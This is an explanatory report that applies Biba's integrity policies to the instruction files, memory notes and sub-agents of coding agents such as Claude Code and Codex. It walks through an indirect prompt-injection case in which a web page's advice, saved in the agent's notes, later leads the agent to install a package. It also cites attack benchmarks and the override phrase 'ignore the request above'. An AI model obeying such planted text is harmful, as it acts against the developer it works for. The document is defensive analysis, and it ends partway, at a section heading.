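# Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models applied to the instructions and notes of AI agents

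## How an agent's instructions and notes raise an integrity problem

The Biba and Clark-Wilson models are sets of computer security rules that protect data people rely on from corruption by untrusted data. Kenneth Biba published the first in 1977 at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US government. His model ranks the parts of a computer system by how far they can be trusted and restricts reading and writing between the ranks. David Clark and David Wilson published the second in 1987 and based it on commercial bookkeeping. Their model allows only certified programs to change important records and forbids any one person from carrying out a sensitive transaction alone.

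AI agents again raise the integrity problem that the Biba and Clark-Wilson models address. An agent follows its owner's instructions, reads web pages and mail that anyone may have written, and keeps notes that it rereads later. If a stranger's sentence ends up in those notes, the agent may act on it as though it came from the owner.

### What an agent reads

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition. The model only takes in text and puts out text. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including assembling the model's input, running its tool calls and storing its files.

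*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends text to the model, which replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the earlier text, and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. All the text the model receives at a given step is its *context*.

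The harness appends each file the model opens to the context, where the file stays, a few lines below the user's request, until the harness has to compress the context because it has grown too long. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by replacing the conversation with a structured summary. From then on, the model may be working from a paraphrase of a web page rather than the page itself.

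Six kinds of text matter for what follows.

| Text | Who writes it | When it enters the context | Is the agent meant to obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly the maker of the agent | At the start | Yes |
| User message | The person at the keyboard | Whenever that person types | Yes |
| Instruction file | The user, the team or the organisation | At the start, or when work reaches its directory | Yes |
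| Notes | The agent | At the start of later sessions, or on demand | Unclear |
| Tool results | Whatever program ran, and whoever supplied its data | After each tool call | No |
| Web pages | Anyone | After the agent fetches them | No |

System prompts, user messages and instruction files are *instruction channels*, which carry text that the model is meant to obey. The user may never see some of this text. For example, in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a Claude Code session, the system prompt always loads first and stays hidden. An agent's notes are harder to classify because most of them record information, but some record instructions from others, such as a correction that the user does not want to repeat.

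Harnesses mark the difference between channels to some extent. In Codex, according to Bolin, each item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A role indicates to the model how much weight to give the text, but the model may not follow it, because models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

### How Claude Code and Codex load instructions and notes

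Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents two ways of carrying knowledge from one session to the next. People write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, and the model writes notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory.

An organisation can install a CLAUDE.md for everyone who uses a machine, each user can keep a personal one, and a project can have one in its repository, shared through version control. Claude Code joins these files into one text, the broadest first, and adds any it finds in directories above the working directory. If a project has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md, a file that other coding agents also use. No file overrides another, and if two conflict, the model may follow either. The model receives the joined text as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic says that the model treats this text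 as "context, not enforced configuration", and does not guarantee strict compliance.

A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files by naming their paths. Claude Code applies a small integrity rule to these imports, though Anthropic does not use the word "integrity". When a project's file imports something from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time, because other people can commit files to a shared project. It normally loads the imports in the user's personal file without asking, because the user wrote that file.

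Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. As the model works, it decides what is worth keeping and saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches that the user has confirmed, the state of ongoing work, and pointers to information held elsewhere. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, of an index file named MEMORY.md. The model opens the longer note files when it needs them. Notes stay on disk until the user or the model edits or deletes them, but Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period. The only full record of what the model had been reading when it wrote a note can therefore be deleted while the note remains.

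The two mechanisms are not strictly separate either, because the model can also write to the instruction file, CLAUDE.md, when a user tells it to.

Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* in May 2026, it builds a chain of instructions once per run. It takes one file from the user's Codex directory, then at most one from each directory between the project root and the working directory, starting at the root. It joins the files with blank lines and, by default, stops adding them at 32 kibibytes. Guidance from a nearer directory overrides guidance from a more distant one because it comes later in the prompt.

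Remembered notes were off by default in Codex at that date. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, when a user turns them on, the harness waits until a conversation has gone idle, condenses it in the background into local files, and inserts those memories into future sessions. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or in checked-in documentation. One setting excludes from the memories any conversation that used web search or certain outside tools. It discards harmless conversations along with dangerous ones, but it goes by where text came from and needs no judgement about what the text means.

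OpenAI offered an optional preview feature that builds memories from what is on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that if the user browses a site with malicious instructions for agents, "Codex may follow those instructions".

Apart from such switches, notes carry no record of their origin or authority. In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) name Claude Code and Codex among the products that keep memory across sessions, and object that harnesses do not record who may act on that memory. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about OpenClaw and related agents, which run permanently on a user's machine. At every start, these agents reload their memory and configuration files and treat them as authoritative without checking their integrity.

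### Prompt injection, integrity and confidentiality

*Prompt injection* is text in material the agent reads that gets it to act against its owner's instructions. The text may sit in a web page, an email, a code comment or the output of a tool. It may act at once, or the agent may store it and act on it weeks later. (Some writers, Hu and colleagues among them, also speak of direct prompt injection, where another user of a shared agent types the hostile instruction. The indirect kind is the one that matters here.)

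This integrity problem is hard to prevent because an agent can't safely ignore everything in the documents it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change what an agent does, because otherwise the agent could not learn to use the tool. They compare this to dynamic code loading, where a program fetches more code while it runs, which they say is still a difficult problem. An agent's owner wants it to learn from strangers without taking orders from them, but the same sentence can serve as information or as an order.

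This is a problem of *integrity*, which concerns who may change or influence a thing, rather than *confidentiality*, which concerns who may learn it. A text can have either property without the other. Anyone can read the AGENTS.md of an open-source project, and that does no harm as long as only the maintainers can change it. Few people may see a private email from a stranger, but nobody has vouched for its contents.

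Attacks on agents often breach integrity and confidentiality together, which makes the two easy to confuse. Niu and colleagues built SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 adversarial tasks that include attacks through stored memory and through documents. They planted marked credentials in the agent's workspace and checked whether the markers turned up where they should not, such as in an outgoing message. The overall success rate of the attacks ranged from 20% to 70% across fifteen combinations of agent platform and model. Taken alone, a check of this sort detects a corrupted agent only by the secrets it leaks, so it would miss an attack that only changed which package the agent installs. Hu and colleagues focus on integrity instead. Their design, which they have not yet implemented, is meant to keep untrusted text from gaining the user's authority or triggering an outside action such as a payment,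 and they do not claim that it keeps anything secret.

### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

Access control describes a system in terms of subjects and objects. A *subject* is something that reads and writes, usually a program running on a person's behalf. An *object* is something a subject reads or writes, such as a file. An *integrity level* ranks how far a subject or object can be trusted to be free of corruption. A low level means only that nobody the owner trusts vouches for the subject or object, so a web page at the lowest level may still be entirely accurate.

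For an agent, the simplest choice is to treat the whole session as the subject, meaning the model together with the harness that carries out its calls. Web pages, notes and instruction files are then objects. A tool is an object when somebody edits its code and a subject when it runs and writes a file. Treating the session as one subject is coarse, since the session may read forty documents from forty authors, but it matches the way all forty end up in one context.

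Rules about subjects and objects have no effect unless something enforces them. A *reference monitor* enforces them by checking every access against a policy. The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must be complete, so that no access bypasses it; protected, so that the subjects it controls cannot alter it or its policy; and provably correct, which in practice means small enough for people to analyse fully.

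Agents make each requirement harder to meet, including completeness. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program may touch and whether it may use the network. According to Bolin, it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging outside services into agents, have to enforce their own guardrails. A policy enforced only in that sandbox would not cover those tools. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the monitor must check each request afresh, because trust levels may have changed since the last one. A session's trust level could change, for example, after it reads a stranger's web page.

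The language model would make a poor monitor in terms of protection and correctness. Text that it reads can sway it, so it lacks protection, and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still exploit the remaining 1%.

The harness is a better place for these checks. Claude Code already lets a user attach a hook, a shell command that runs before a tool call and can block it regardless of the model's output. Hu and colleagues likewise put their checks into a small trusted part of the harness that the model cannot bypass. A harness can detect which file the model opens, which tool it calls and with what arguments, but not which sentence in the context led to the call.

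### The package and the note

The example used throughout is a developer running a coding agent on a company project. The instruction file and the developer's own messages have integrity level 3, approved internal tools such as the company's build server have level 2, and web pages have level 1. The numbers indicate only order. Hu and colleagues use a comparable scale, with the user's messages at the top and tool outputs and web searches at the bottom, though they would put an instruction file written by a teammate somewhere in between.

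On a Monday, the developer asks the agent to find out why the project no longer builds. The agent searches the web and opens a page about the same error, with advice to always install a certain package from a certain address. The agent judges this worth remembering and writes a note: "Always install the package from that address."

A week later the developer starts a new session for a different job. The harness loads the note into the new context along with the instruction file, which has rules about running tests and naming branches. Both are short, written in plain English, and use the word "always". The web page is not in the context, and the note does not mention it. The new job needs the package, so the agent installs it from the address in the note, on the developer's machine and with the developer's permissions.

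The page's author may have given honest advice about an address that somebody else has since taken over. Nobody touched the instruction file or broke into anything, and the harness worked as designed.

The example doesn't specify the integrity level of the note, or of the first session once it has read the page. A harness could intervene when the agent opens the page, when it writes the note, when the note is loaded a week later, or when the agent calls the installer. Which rule, applied at which of these moments, would stop the page from acting as an instruction and still let the agent use what it read?

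## Biba's rules for reading, writing and calling

Biba's 1977 MITRE report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, contains three sets of rules that could apply to the package and the note, and each would take effect at a different moment. Biba wrote it for the US Air Force, which was building a secure version of Multics, an operating system that many people used at once. On such a system, one user's program could easily run another user's code.

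### Integrity as keeping to a code of behaviour

Biba starts from the dictionary meaning of integrity: a person has integrity if they stick to a standard, whether or not the standard is good. In the same way, part of a computer system has integrity if people can trust it to "adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". An agent's instruction file therefore has full integrity as long as it still contains what its maintainers wrote, even if they wrote that the agent should skip every test.

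The definition assumes that somebody outside the system has already established that a program behaves properly. The rules then keep others from corrupting it. This assumption only partly holds for an agent, because a person can read and approve an instruction file, but nobody has proved that a language model meets a specification. At best, Biba's rules keep a session as trustworthy as it was when it started.

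Biba calls an improper modification *sabotage*. A threat is external if it comes from another part of the system, and internal if it comes from the part under threat. It is direct if the attacker changes the target itself, and indirect if the attacker supplies data or code that does the damage when the target uses it. Biba compares a direct threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poison hidden in food.

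| Threat | Biba's example | Counterpart in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| External, direct | One program overwrites another's code | A stranger's program rewrites the instruction file |
| External, indirect | One program foists a malicious subroutine on another | Advice from a web page ends up in the agent's notes |
| Internal, direct | A program modifies its own code | The agent rewrites its own instruction file |
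| Internal, indirect | A program modifies its own code by accident, through a bad pointer | The agent misremembers a package's name, notes it down and relies on it later |

The package example is an external, indirect threat. Biba writes that to stop such threats, a system must determine at each access where the information first came from and what path it took, but the notes of today's coding agents don't record either.

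Biba leaves internal threats to program verification. A monitor that controls access to whole files cannot check what an authorised program writes inside one, so somebody has to check the program beforehand. He also concedes that his policies do little against accidents, because a program with enough privilege will sometimes make a damaging mistake. The misremembered package name would pass every rule below if the session had read only trusted text, and the model has not been verified to rule out such mistakes.

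### Reading, writing, invoking and executing

The rules cover observing, modifying and calling. In Biba's definition, a subject *observes* information when the information affects the state the subject ends up in. An agent can therefore observe a passage in its context even when instructed to ignore it, since the text can still affect what the model writes next. A subject *modifies* information when doing so could leave a later observer in a different state.

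The third kind, *invocation*, is a request from one subject to another, such as a call to a running service. Biba treats it as a special case of modification because the call changes the state of the receiving subject.

A subject executes an object when it takes instructions from it, which is different from invoking. Because the subject must first read those instructions, Biba counts executing as reading and applies the read rule to both.

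This suits a language model well, because a model takes in a stranger's web page and its owner's orders by the same process, whereas an ordinary computer can read a file as data without running it. Some policies change a program's privileges only when it formally invokes something. *Security Policies*, a survey by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, calls it more prudent to change them when the program reads something, because attackers also use code that nobody formally invokes, such as a macro inside a document.

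Tool descriptions are a similar case for agents. A description is ordinary prose about what a tool does, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that it acts as code because it is part of the model's input. The server that supplies the tool can also change the description after the user has installed the tool. Under Biba's rule, when a harness loads the description, the session reads an object that should have the integrity level of whoever can edit it.

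### How subjects and objects get their levels

Biba gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. A single confidentiality label cannot express both requirements, so integrity needs its own levels.

Biba sets an object's integrity level by how much damage its sabotage could do. A subject's level depends on how far its user can be trusted, and should be no higher than the job requires. An agent's notes file should have a high level, because a corrupted file can mislead every later session. But the agent that writes to it may warrant a low level if it has been reading strangers' web pages.

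### The three policies

Biba calls the policies *mandatory*, meaning that users and their programs cannot alter them at will. All three have the same write rule, no write-up:

s may modify o only if level(o) ≤ level(s)

Here s is any subject and o any object. The policies differ in how they treat reading.

The *ring policy* keeps all levels fixed and lets a subject read anything.

The *strict policy* also keeps levels fixed, but adds a read rule, no read-down:

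s may read o only if level(s) ≤ level(o)

The *low-water-mark policy* lets a subject read anything, but lowers the subject to match. After s reads o:

new level(s) = min(level(s), level(o))

A subject's level can therefore fall but never rise. Biba's full levels combine a rank with a set of *compartments* (subject areas such as logistics or budgets), so a subject can lose rank, compartments or both. The minimum of two levels takes the lower rank and keeps only the compartments both levels share. Suppose a session with the top rank and both compartments reads a top-ranked logistics file and then a top-ranked budget file. It keeps its rank but has no compartments left, so it may no longer write to either file. The example in this report needs only ranks.

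The strict policy reverses the rules of the Bell-LaPadula model, which was designed earlier to protect military secrets. Bell-LaPadula stops a subject from reading above its level or writing below it, so secrets cannot flow down. Biba's policy reverses both restrictions so that corruption cannot flow up. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an electricity utility, where the systems that dispatch power and read meters may feed data into customer billing, but billing may not feed data back to them.

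Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, shows that software built to enforce either the Bell-LaPadula or the Biba model can enforce the other if the order of the labels is reversed. However, a system that protects both confidentiality and integrity needs two labels on every subject and object. If it uses one label for both, a subject can read and write only objects with its own label.

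### Why information cannot reach a higher level

Biba proves that the strict and low-water-mark policies stop indirect as well as direct sabotage. The proof uses a *transfer path*, a chain in which one subject reads an object and writes a second, another subject reads the second and writes a third, and so on. In the package example, the path runs from the web page through Monday's session to the note, then through the next week's session to the developer's machine.

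In a chain of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁ and subjects s₁, …, sₙ, each subject sᵢ reads oᵢ and then writes oᵢ₊₁. The theorem is that level(oₙ₊₁) ≤ level(o₁), which means the last object's integrity level is no higher than the first's, however long the chain is.

For the strict policy, the proof has four steps:

1. Subject sᵢ read oᵢ, so by the read rule level(sᵢ) ≤ level(oᵢ).
2. It then wrote oᵢ₊₁, so by the write rule level(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(sᵢ).
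3. Together these give level(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(oᵢ), so no single link leads upwards.
4. This holds for every link, so level(oₙ₊₁) ≤ level(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ level(o₁).

Under the low-water-mark policy, only the first step of the proof changes. The read always succeeds, but afterwards the subject's level is the minimum of its old level and level(oᵢ), so it is at most level(oᵢ). Later reads can lower it further but never raise it. The write rule then applies to the lowered level, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

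Biba assumes here that each access finishes before the next begins, and that the subject reads before it writes. A session that edits the instruction file and then opens a web page has carried nothing from the page to the file. A harness that runs several tool calls at once would have to lower the session's level before any of the page's text reaches the model.

The proof fails for the ring policy because nothing replaces step 1. The write rule still gives level(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(sᵢ), but no rule connects level(sᵢ) with level(oᵢ). A session at level 3 is allowed to read a page at level 1 and then write the page's text to a file at level 3, which moves the text up two levels.

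The proof does not consider what a subject does with the text it reads. Sandhu explains that without knowledge of a program's behaviour, one has to assume that anything it reads may flow into anything it writes. This assumption can be too pessimistic for an ordinary program whose code an analyst can follow. It is easier to defend for an agent, because the harness cannot detect which sentence in the context led to a tool call. The drawback is that a session that opened a page but made no use of it still counts as contaminated.

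The theorem also covers only the reads and writes that the monitor controls. Sandhu says models of this kind don't cover covert channels, which are indirect signals between programs, such as one program taking up memory so that another notices the shortage. The theorem's protection also depends on people assigning the right levels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, credited to the programmer Simon Willison, in which someone tricks a user into pasting untrusted text into a message. The system then labels the text as the user's own, and every later step relies on that label.

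### Calling tools and sub-agents

All three policies share a rule about invocation:

s₁ may invoke s₂ only if level(s₂) ≤ level(s₁)

Biba's rule for calling lets a subject call only subjects at or below its own integrity level. Without this rule, a subject could get a more trusted one to make changes on its behalf. A session at level 3 may call the company's build server at level 2, but a session that has fallen to level 1 may not.

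Getting an answer back is harder, because Biba describes a call that returns as two invocations. The caller signals the other subject and waits, and the other subject signals back. Each needs the right to invoke the other, so under the rule both must have the same level. In general, he doesn't even allow the caller to learn whether its request succeeded. An agent could hardly work this way, because it needs the output of its tools to decide what to do next. A harness can instead treat the output as an object at the tool's level and apply the read rule to it. Reading the build server's log would then lower the session to level 2 under the low-water-mark policy, while the strict policy would prevent the session from reading the log at all.

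Programs also sometimes need to call more trusted programs, as when an ordinary program requests a service from the *kernel*, the trusted core of the operating system. Biba named his ring policy after the hardware protection rings in Multics. In Multics, a less trusted program could enter a more trusted ring only at fixed points called gates, and Biba recommends that the kernel copy the caller's arguments into its own storage and check them there. A tool that accepts only a branch name from a fixed list could serve as a gate for an agent, but many tools are less restrictive. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that an agent's tool interface depends on a natural-language description, which nobody can check formally and whose wording can redirect a call.

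The invocation rule also applies to *sub-agents*, which are agents launched by another agent to do part of its task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main session in Claude Code writes a delegation message, and the sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context and its own permissions. But if the main session has read the web page, its delegation message may carry the page's advice into that fresh context, and the sub-agent will take the message as its task. Biba's rule would keep the sub-agent at or below the level of the session that called it.

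The sub-agent's report then comes back under a header stating that any instructions in it carry no authority from the user. Claude Code also scans the report for text that imitates its own messages. Anthropic says the scan does not change what an instruction in the report can do, and that any tool call that follows still goes through the session's usual permission checks. Under Biba's rules, by contrast, a main session at level 3 either could not read a report from a sub-agent at level 1 or would drop to level 1 by reading it.

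*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way round this. The sub-agent reads the untrusted data, writes a message and returns it in a labelled container. The main agent can forward the message without reading it, so its own integrity level does not change. This works when the main agent only has to pass the text along, but not when it has to reason about the text.

### The package example under each policy

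Web pages are still at level 1 and the build server at level 2. Suppose the sessions start at level 3 because they act for the developer, and the notes file and the developer's machine are also at level 3.

| Step | Low-water-mark policy | Ring policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's session opens the web page | Allowed, and the session falls to 1 | Allowed, and the session stays at 3 | Refused |
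| It starts a build on the build server | Refused | Allowed | Allowed, but it may not read the log |
| It writes the page's advice in the notes file | Refused | Allowed | It has no advice to write |
| The next week's session loads the notes file | The advice is missing | The advice is there | The advice is missing |
| That session installs the package from the page's address | It has no address to use | Allowed | It has no address to use |

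Under the ring policy, the installation succeeds without breaking any rule. The policy would still stop a program at level 1 from directly sabotaging the notes file by overwriting it. Giving the notes file a lower level would not help, because the policy lets a session at level 3 read a file of any level and stay at level 3.

The other two policies block the path, but they also prevent the agent from doing some of the developer's work. Under the low-water-mark policy, once the agent looks up the error, it cannot run a build to test the fix. Under the strict policy, it cannot look up the error or read the log of a build it started. The developer could run the session at level 2, in line with Biba's advice to keep levels low. The agent could then read both the log and the instruction file, but it could not change anything at level 3 or open the page.

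A second notes file at level 1 would preserve some of the work. Under the low-water-mark policy, Monday's session could save the advice there, but a later session that opened the file would fall to level 1 and could not install anything on the developer's machine. Under the strict policy, the developer could start a separate session at level 1 to do the research, but no session at level 3 could read its notes.

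So even if the page is right and the developer has checked the address, the agent cannot both read the advice and act on it. None of the three policies has a rule for raising a level. Using the page safely requires *endorsement*, an authorised decision to raise the integrity level of a piece of data. Biba's policies leave that decision to people outside the system.

### Biba's objections to his own policies

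Biba knew about most of these drawbacks and wrote that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. Each read can change what a program may write, which makes programming awkward. A program can read one object and lose the right to modify another that it needs, and the only remedy is to restart the program. This happened in Monday's session, which could no longer call the build server after it opened the web page. Restarting is easier for an agent than for many programs, but the new session will not have the information from the old one unless it reads it somewhere.

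Biba objects to the ring policy because it makes each subject responsible for checking what it reads. Somebody would then have to verify that every program checks its input properly. He sees no assurance that checks outside the kernel will work, so he concludes that the policy gives no effective protection against indirect sabotage. Telling an agent to be careful with web pages relies on the same kind of check, and a model that nobody has verified does the checking.

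Biba recommends the strict policy, though he accepts that some users will find it too cumbersome because it puts many objects out of a subject's reach. It gives the most protection he considers practicable, and its simplicity makes it the easiest to enforce with confidence. A subject also recovers easily from trying to read something it shouldn't, because the system refuses the read and the subject stays at its old level. Where the strict policy is too cumbersome, he suggests the ring policy. A coding agent that has to search the web would probably need the ring policy, which would let the package through.

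Biba also describes two variants of the low-water-mark policy. In one, a subject may write to a higher object, but the object then falls to the subject's level. He thinks this is poorly suited to a computer system, because careless behaviour would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level. The instruction file would fall to level 1 the first time a contaminated session edited it.

The other variant is for auditing and blocks nothing. Every subject and object has a *corruption level*, cl, which the system updates at each access:

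- when s reads o, new cl(s) = min(cl(s), cl(o))
- when s writes o, new cl(o) = min(cl(s), cl(o))

The corruption level of an object is the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. If everything in the example starts with a corruption level equal to its integrity level, the web page lowers Monday's session to 1, that session lowers the notes file, the notes file lowers the next session, and the next session lowers whatever it changes on the developer's machine. The developer could then look up which files might be affected. Some would be false alarms because the corruption level is a worst case, though Biba notes that a closer analysis of what each subject did could refine it. He considers auditing useful among people who mostly trust each other, but useless for prevention because it reveals damage only after it happens.

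### How recent papers on agents use Biba's name

Biba proposed more than one policy, but papers on agents often cite him as if he had proposed only one, and they don't all mean the same one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), about agents that operate a computer through its screen, cites him for the strict read rule. *ClawMMU* cites him for the low-water-mark policy and applies it to memory by giving derived text the lowest authority among its inputs.

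Narisetty and colleagues conflate Biba's strict read rule with the low-water-mark policy. They state the read rule as a ban on reading data of lower integrity "without being lowered to that level", and call it Simple Integrity. This describes the low-water-mark policy, since a subject can always read the data if it accepts the lower level. Sandhu uses almost the same name, the Simple-Integrity Property, for the strict rule, under which the subject may not read the data at all. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) traces a rule that denies some memories the authority to trigger actions back to no read-down and no write-up. Because that rule limits acting, it is also closer to the low-water-mark policy than to a ban on reading.

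Textbooks may have contributed to the confusion. Sandhu's tutorial discusses only the strict policy, as the best known of the three, and Anderson and colleagues present it as Biba's basic model, with the low-water mark as a later refinement. Which policy a designer has in mind matters a good deal for an agent. The strict policy keeps the stranger's sentence out of the context of a high-level session, while the low-water-mark policy lets it in and lowers the session's level, so the monitor then has to block every write and call above the new level.

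## Why write protection is not enough when one model reads everything

Coding agents today come closest to Biba's ring policy, which forbids writing up but allows all reading. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a default that lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the machine but write only in the workspace, the directory where the developer started it. Within the workspace, the sandbox blocks writes to certain folders, including the project's version history and Codex's own configuration. Wiesen's examples do not include AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file, so Codex may still be able to edit it.

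### What write protection stops

In the package example, the developer can protect the instruction file by leaving it at level 3 and running the session at level 2. The working folder and the notes file also get level 2, because the agent has to write to both. If the web page tells agents to copy its advice into the instruction file and the model tries to, the harness refuses the write because the file's level is higher than the session's. This also protects the developer's colleagues, whose agents load the same file from the shared repository.

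Niu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they tested OpenClaw and related agents. SeClaw, a security-focused variant of OpenClaw, has fewer configuration settings that anyone can change. This alone ruled out six of their ten configuration attacks.

But the ring policy still allows the package to be installed. Once the session has opened the page, the model can follow the advice and install the package in the working folder immediately, without needing a note to repeat the advice next week. Write protection preserves the maintainers' standing instructions, but it does not affect which text the model follows while it works.

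### Windows integrity levels as a precedent

Windows has had a policy like this since Vista, released in 2007. As Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains, every running program and every file has an integrity level. By default, Windows stops a program from changing anything above its own level, even if the user's ordinary permissions would allow it.

*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, lists Vista's integrity levels as Low, Medium, High and System. Most files were at Medium and critical system files at System. Internet Explorer ran at Low, so an attacker who took over the browser could read most of the user's files but not change them. In Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista*, a malicious email attachment gets a low level because it came from the internet, so when the user opens it, it can read the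 user's data but not overwrite it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, also uses the mechanism and runs its most restricted processes at a level called Untrusted.

Windows doesn't stop a trusted program from reading an untrusted file. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists only three restrictions that a file's label can carry, against writing up, reading up and executing up. Microsoft also decided against lowering a program's integrity level after it reads an untrusted file, partly because the program might already have more trusted files open. Microsoft assumes that programs handling untrusted data either run at a low level or verify the data first, but Windows "does not enforce that constraint".

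Write protection alone leaves paths open between levels. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, an administrator's medium-level and high-level programs share one store of user settings, and both can write to it. Microsoft kept the shared store so that existing applications would still work. A medium-level program can therefore leave a value there that a high-level program later reads, much as an agent can leave a note in one session that it reads in a session the next week.

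Free reading is more dangerous for an agent than for an ordinary program. A hostile file usually has to exploit a bug in the program that opens it. Microsoft acknowledges many such attacks, but programmers can fix each bug once they find it. A web page can steer an agent without any bug, because the model is built to follow written instructions.

OpenAI considered using Windows integrity levels for Codex. Codex would have run at the low level, and the installer would have relabelled the workspace as low so that Codex could write there. Wiesen explains that the team rejected this because every other program running at the low level could then have written to the developer's project. Integrity levels rank how far Windows trusts programs, so they can't be used to give access to one program alone. The team instead created a separate identity for the sandbox and gave that identity permission to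 write in the workspace.

### Instructions and data in one stream of tokens

Biba's MITRE report points out that under the ring policy, each subject has to validate what it reads. An ordinary program can often do this. For example, a program that expects a date can reject anything else.

Databases have a particularly reliable way to keep data from being treated as commands. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its query. With a *parameterised query*, the program first sends the database a query with a blank in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database works out the query's structure before it fills the blank, so whatever the attacker types can only be a name, even if it looks like a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets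 a parser separate code from data.

Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. A harness can insert a page into a template such as "Summarise this page: ___", but the model reads both the request and the page before choosing an action. If the page contains "ignore the request above", no parser has already marked those words as text to summarise.

The reason is how a language model takes in text. It receives *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) starts from the fact that a standard model has only one embedding for each token. The word "install" gets the same numbers in the developer's message as on a stranger's page.

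The model then combines information from across the context through *attention*, which gives each position a weight. Pant and colleagues split the result into two sums:

combined information = Σ (weight × content) over trusted positions + Σ (weight × content) over untrusted positions

If any weight in the second sum is nonzero, the web page contributes to the numbers the model uses to compute its next tool call.

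They also work out how accurately anything could tell, from these numbers alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of numbers that trusted and untrusted text produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. The distributions of embeddings certainly overlap, because instructions and web pages use many of the same words. In later layers, the numbers for each token also depend on the surrounding text, including any marker that opens a user's message. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the distributions still overlap there.

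They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee a property they call *semantic-faithful control*. This property requires decisions about tools, refusals and memory to stay the same when only the form of untrusted text changes, for example when an attacker encodes it differently or adds a meaningless string. Training can cover only some of the endless ways to encode a sentence, so it can't guarantee the property for the rest.

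The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often attacks will succeed. Semantic-faithful control is also weaker than what an agent's owner would want, because it lets decisions depend on what the untrusted text means. A model that installed the package whenever a page recommended it, however the recommendation was encoded, would still satisfy the property.

Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce a separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or software outside the model that authorises tool calls. The markers in today's prompts don't qualify because they are part of the same stream as the text they mark. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

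### How well models separate the two

Models might still learn to separate instructions from data well enough in practice. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure this for single-turn exchanges, using SEP, a dataset of 9,160 cases. Each case has a task, some text to work on, and an unrelated instruction called a probe. The probe appears among the instructions in one run and in the text in another. A model scores high if it carries out the probe in the first run but not in the second. Without the first run, a model that ignored every probe would look perfect.

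In Willison's example from *SEP Dataset*, the system prompt asks for a modern version of a text, the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. A probe added to the end of that sentence asks for the name of the river that runs through London. If "Thames" appears in the answer, the model has obeyed text that it was supposed to rewrite.

None of the models tested in 2024 separated the two reliably, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning solved the problem. Those models are now old, and the tests used obvious commands in short exchanges. An agent reads longer and messier material, much of which was never meant to deceive it.

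*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies this messier case, using test material that contains harmless text that happens to resemble instructions, such as to-do items, formatting hints and traces left by other software. It reports an inverse scaling law, in which larger models resist these stray instructions less well than smaller ones. The package example is similar, since the page's author may have written "always install" in good faith for human readers. Making models more capable may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

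### Training a ranking and marking tokens

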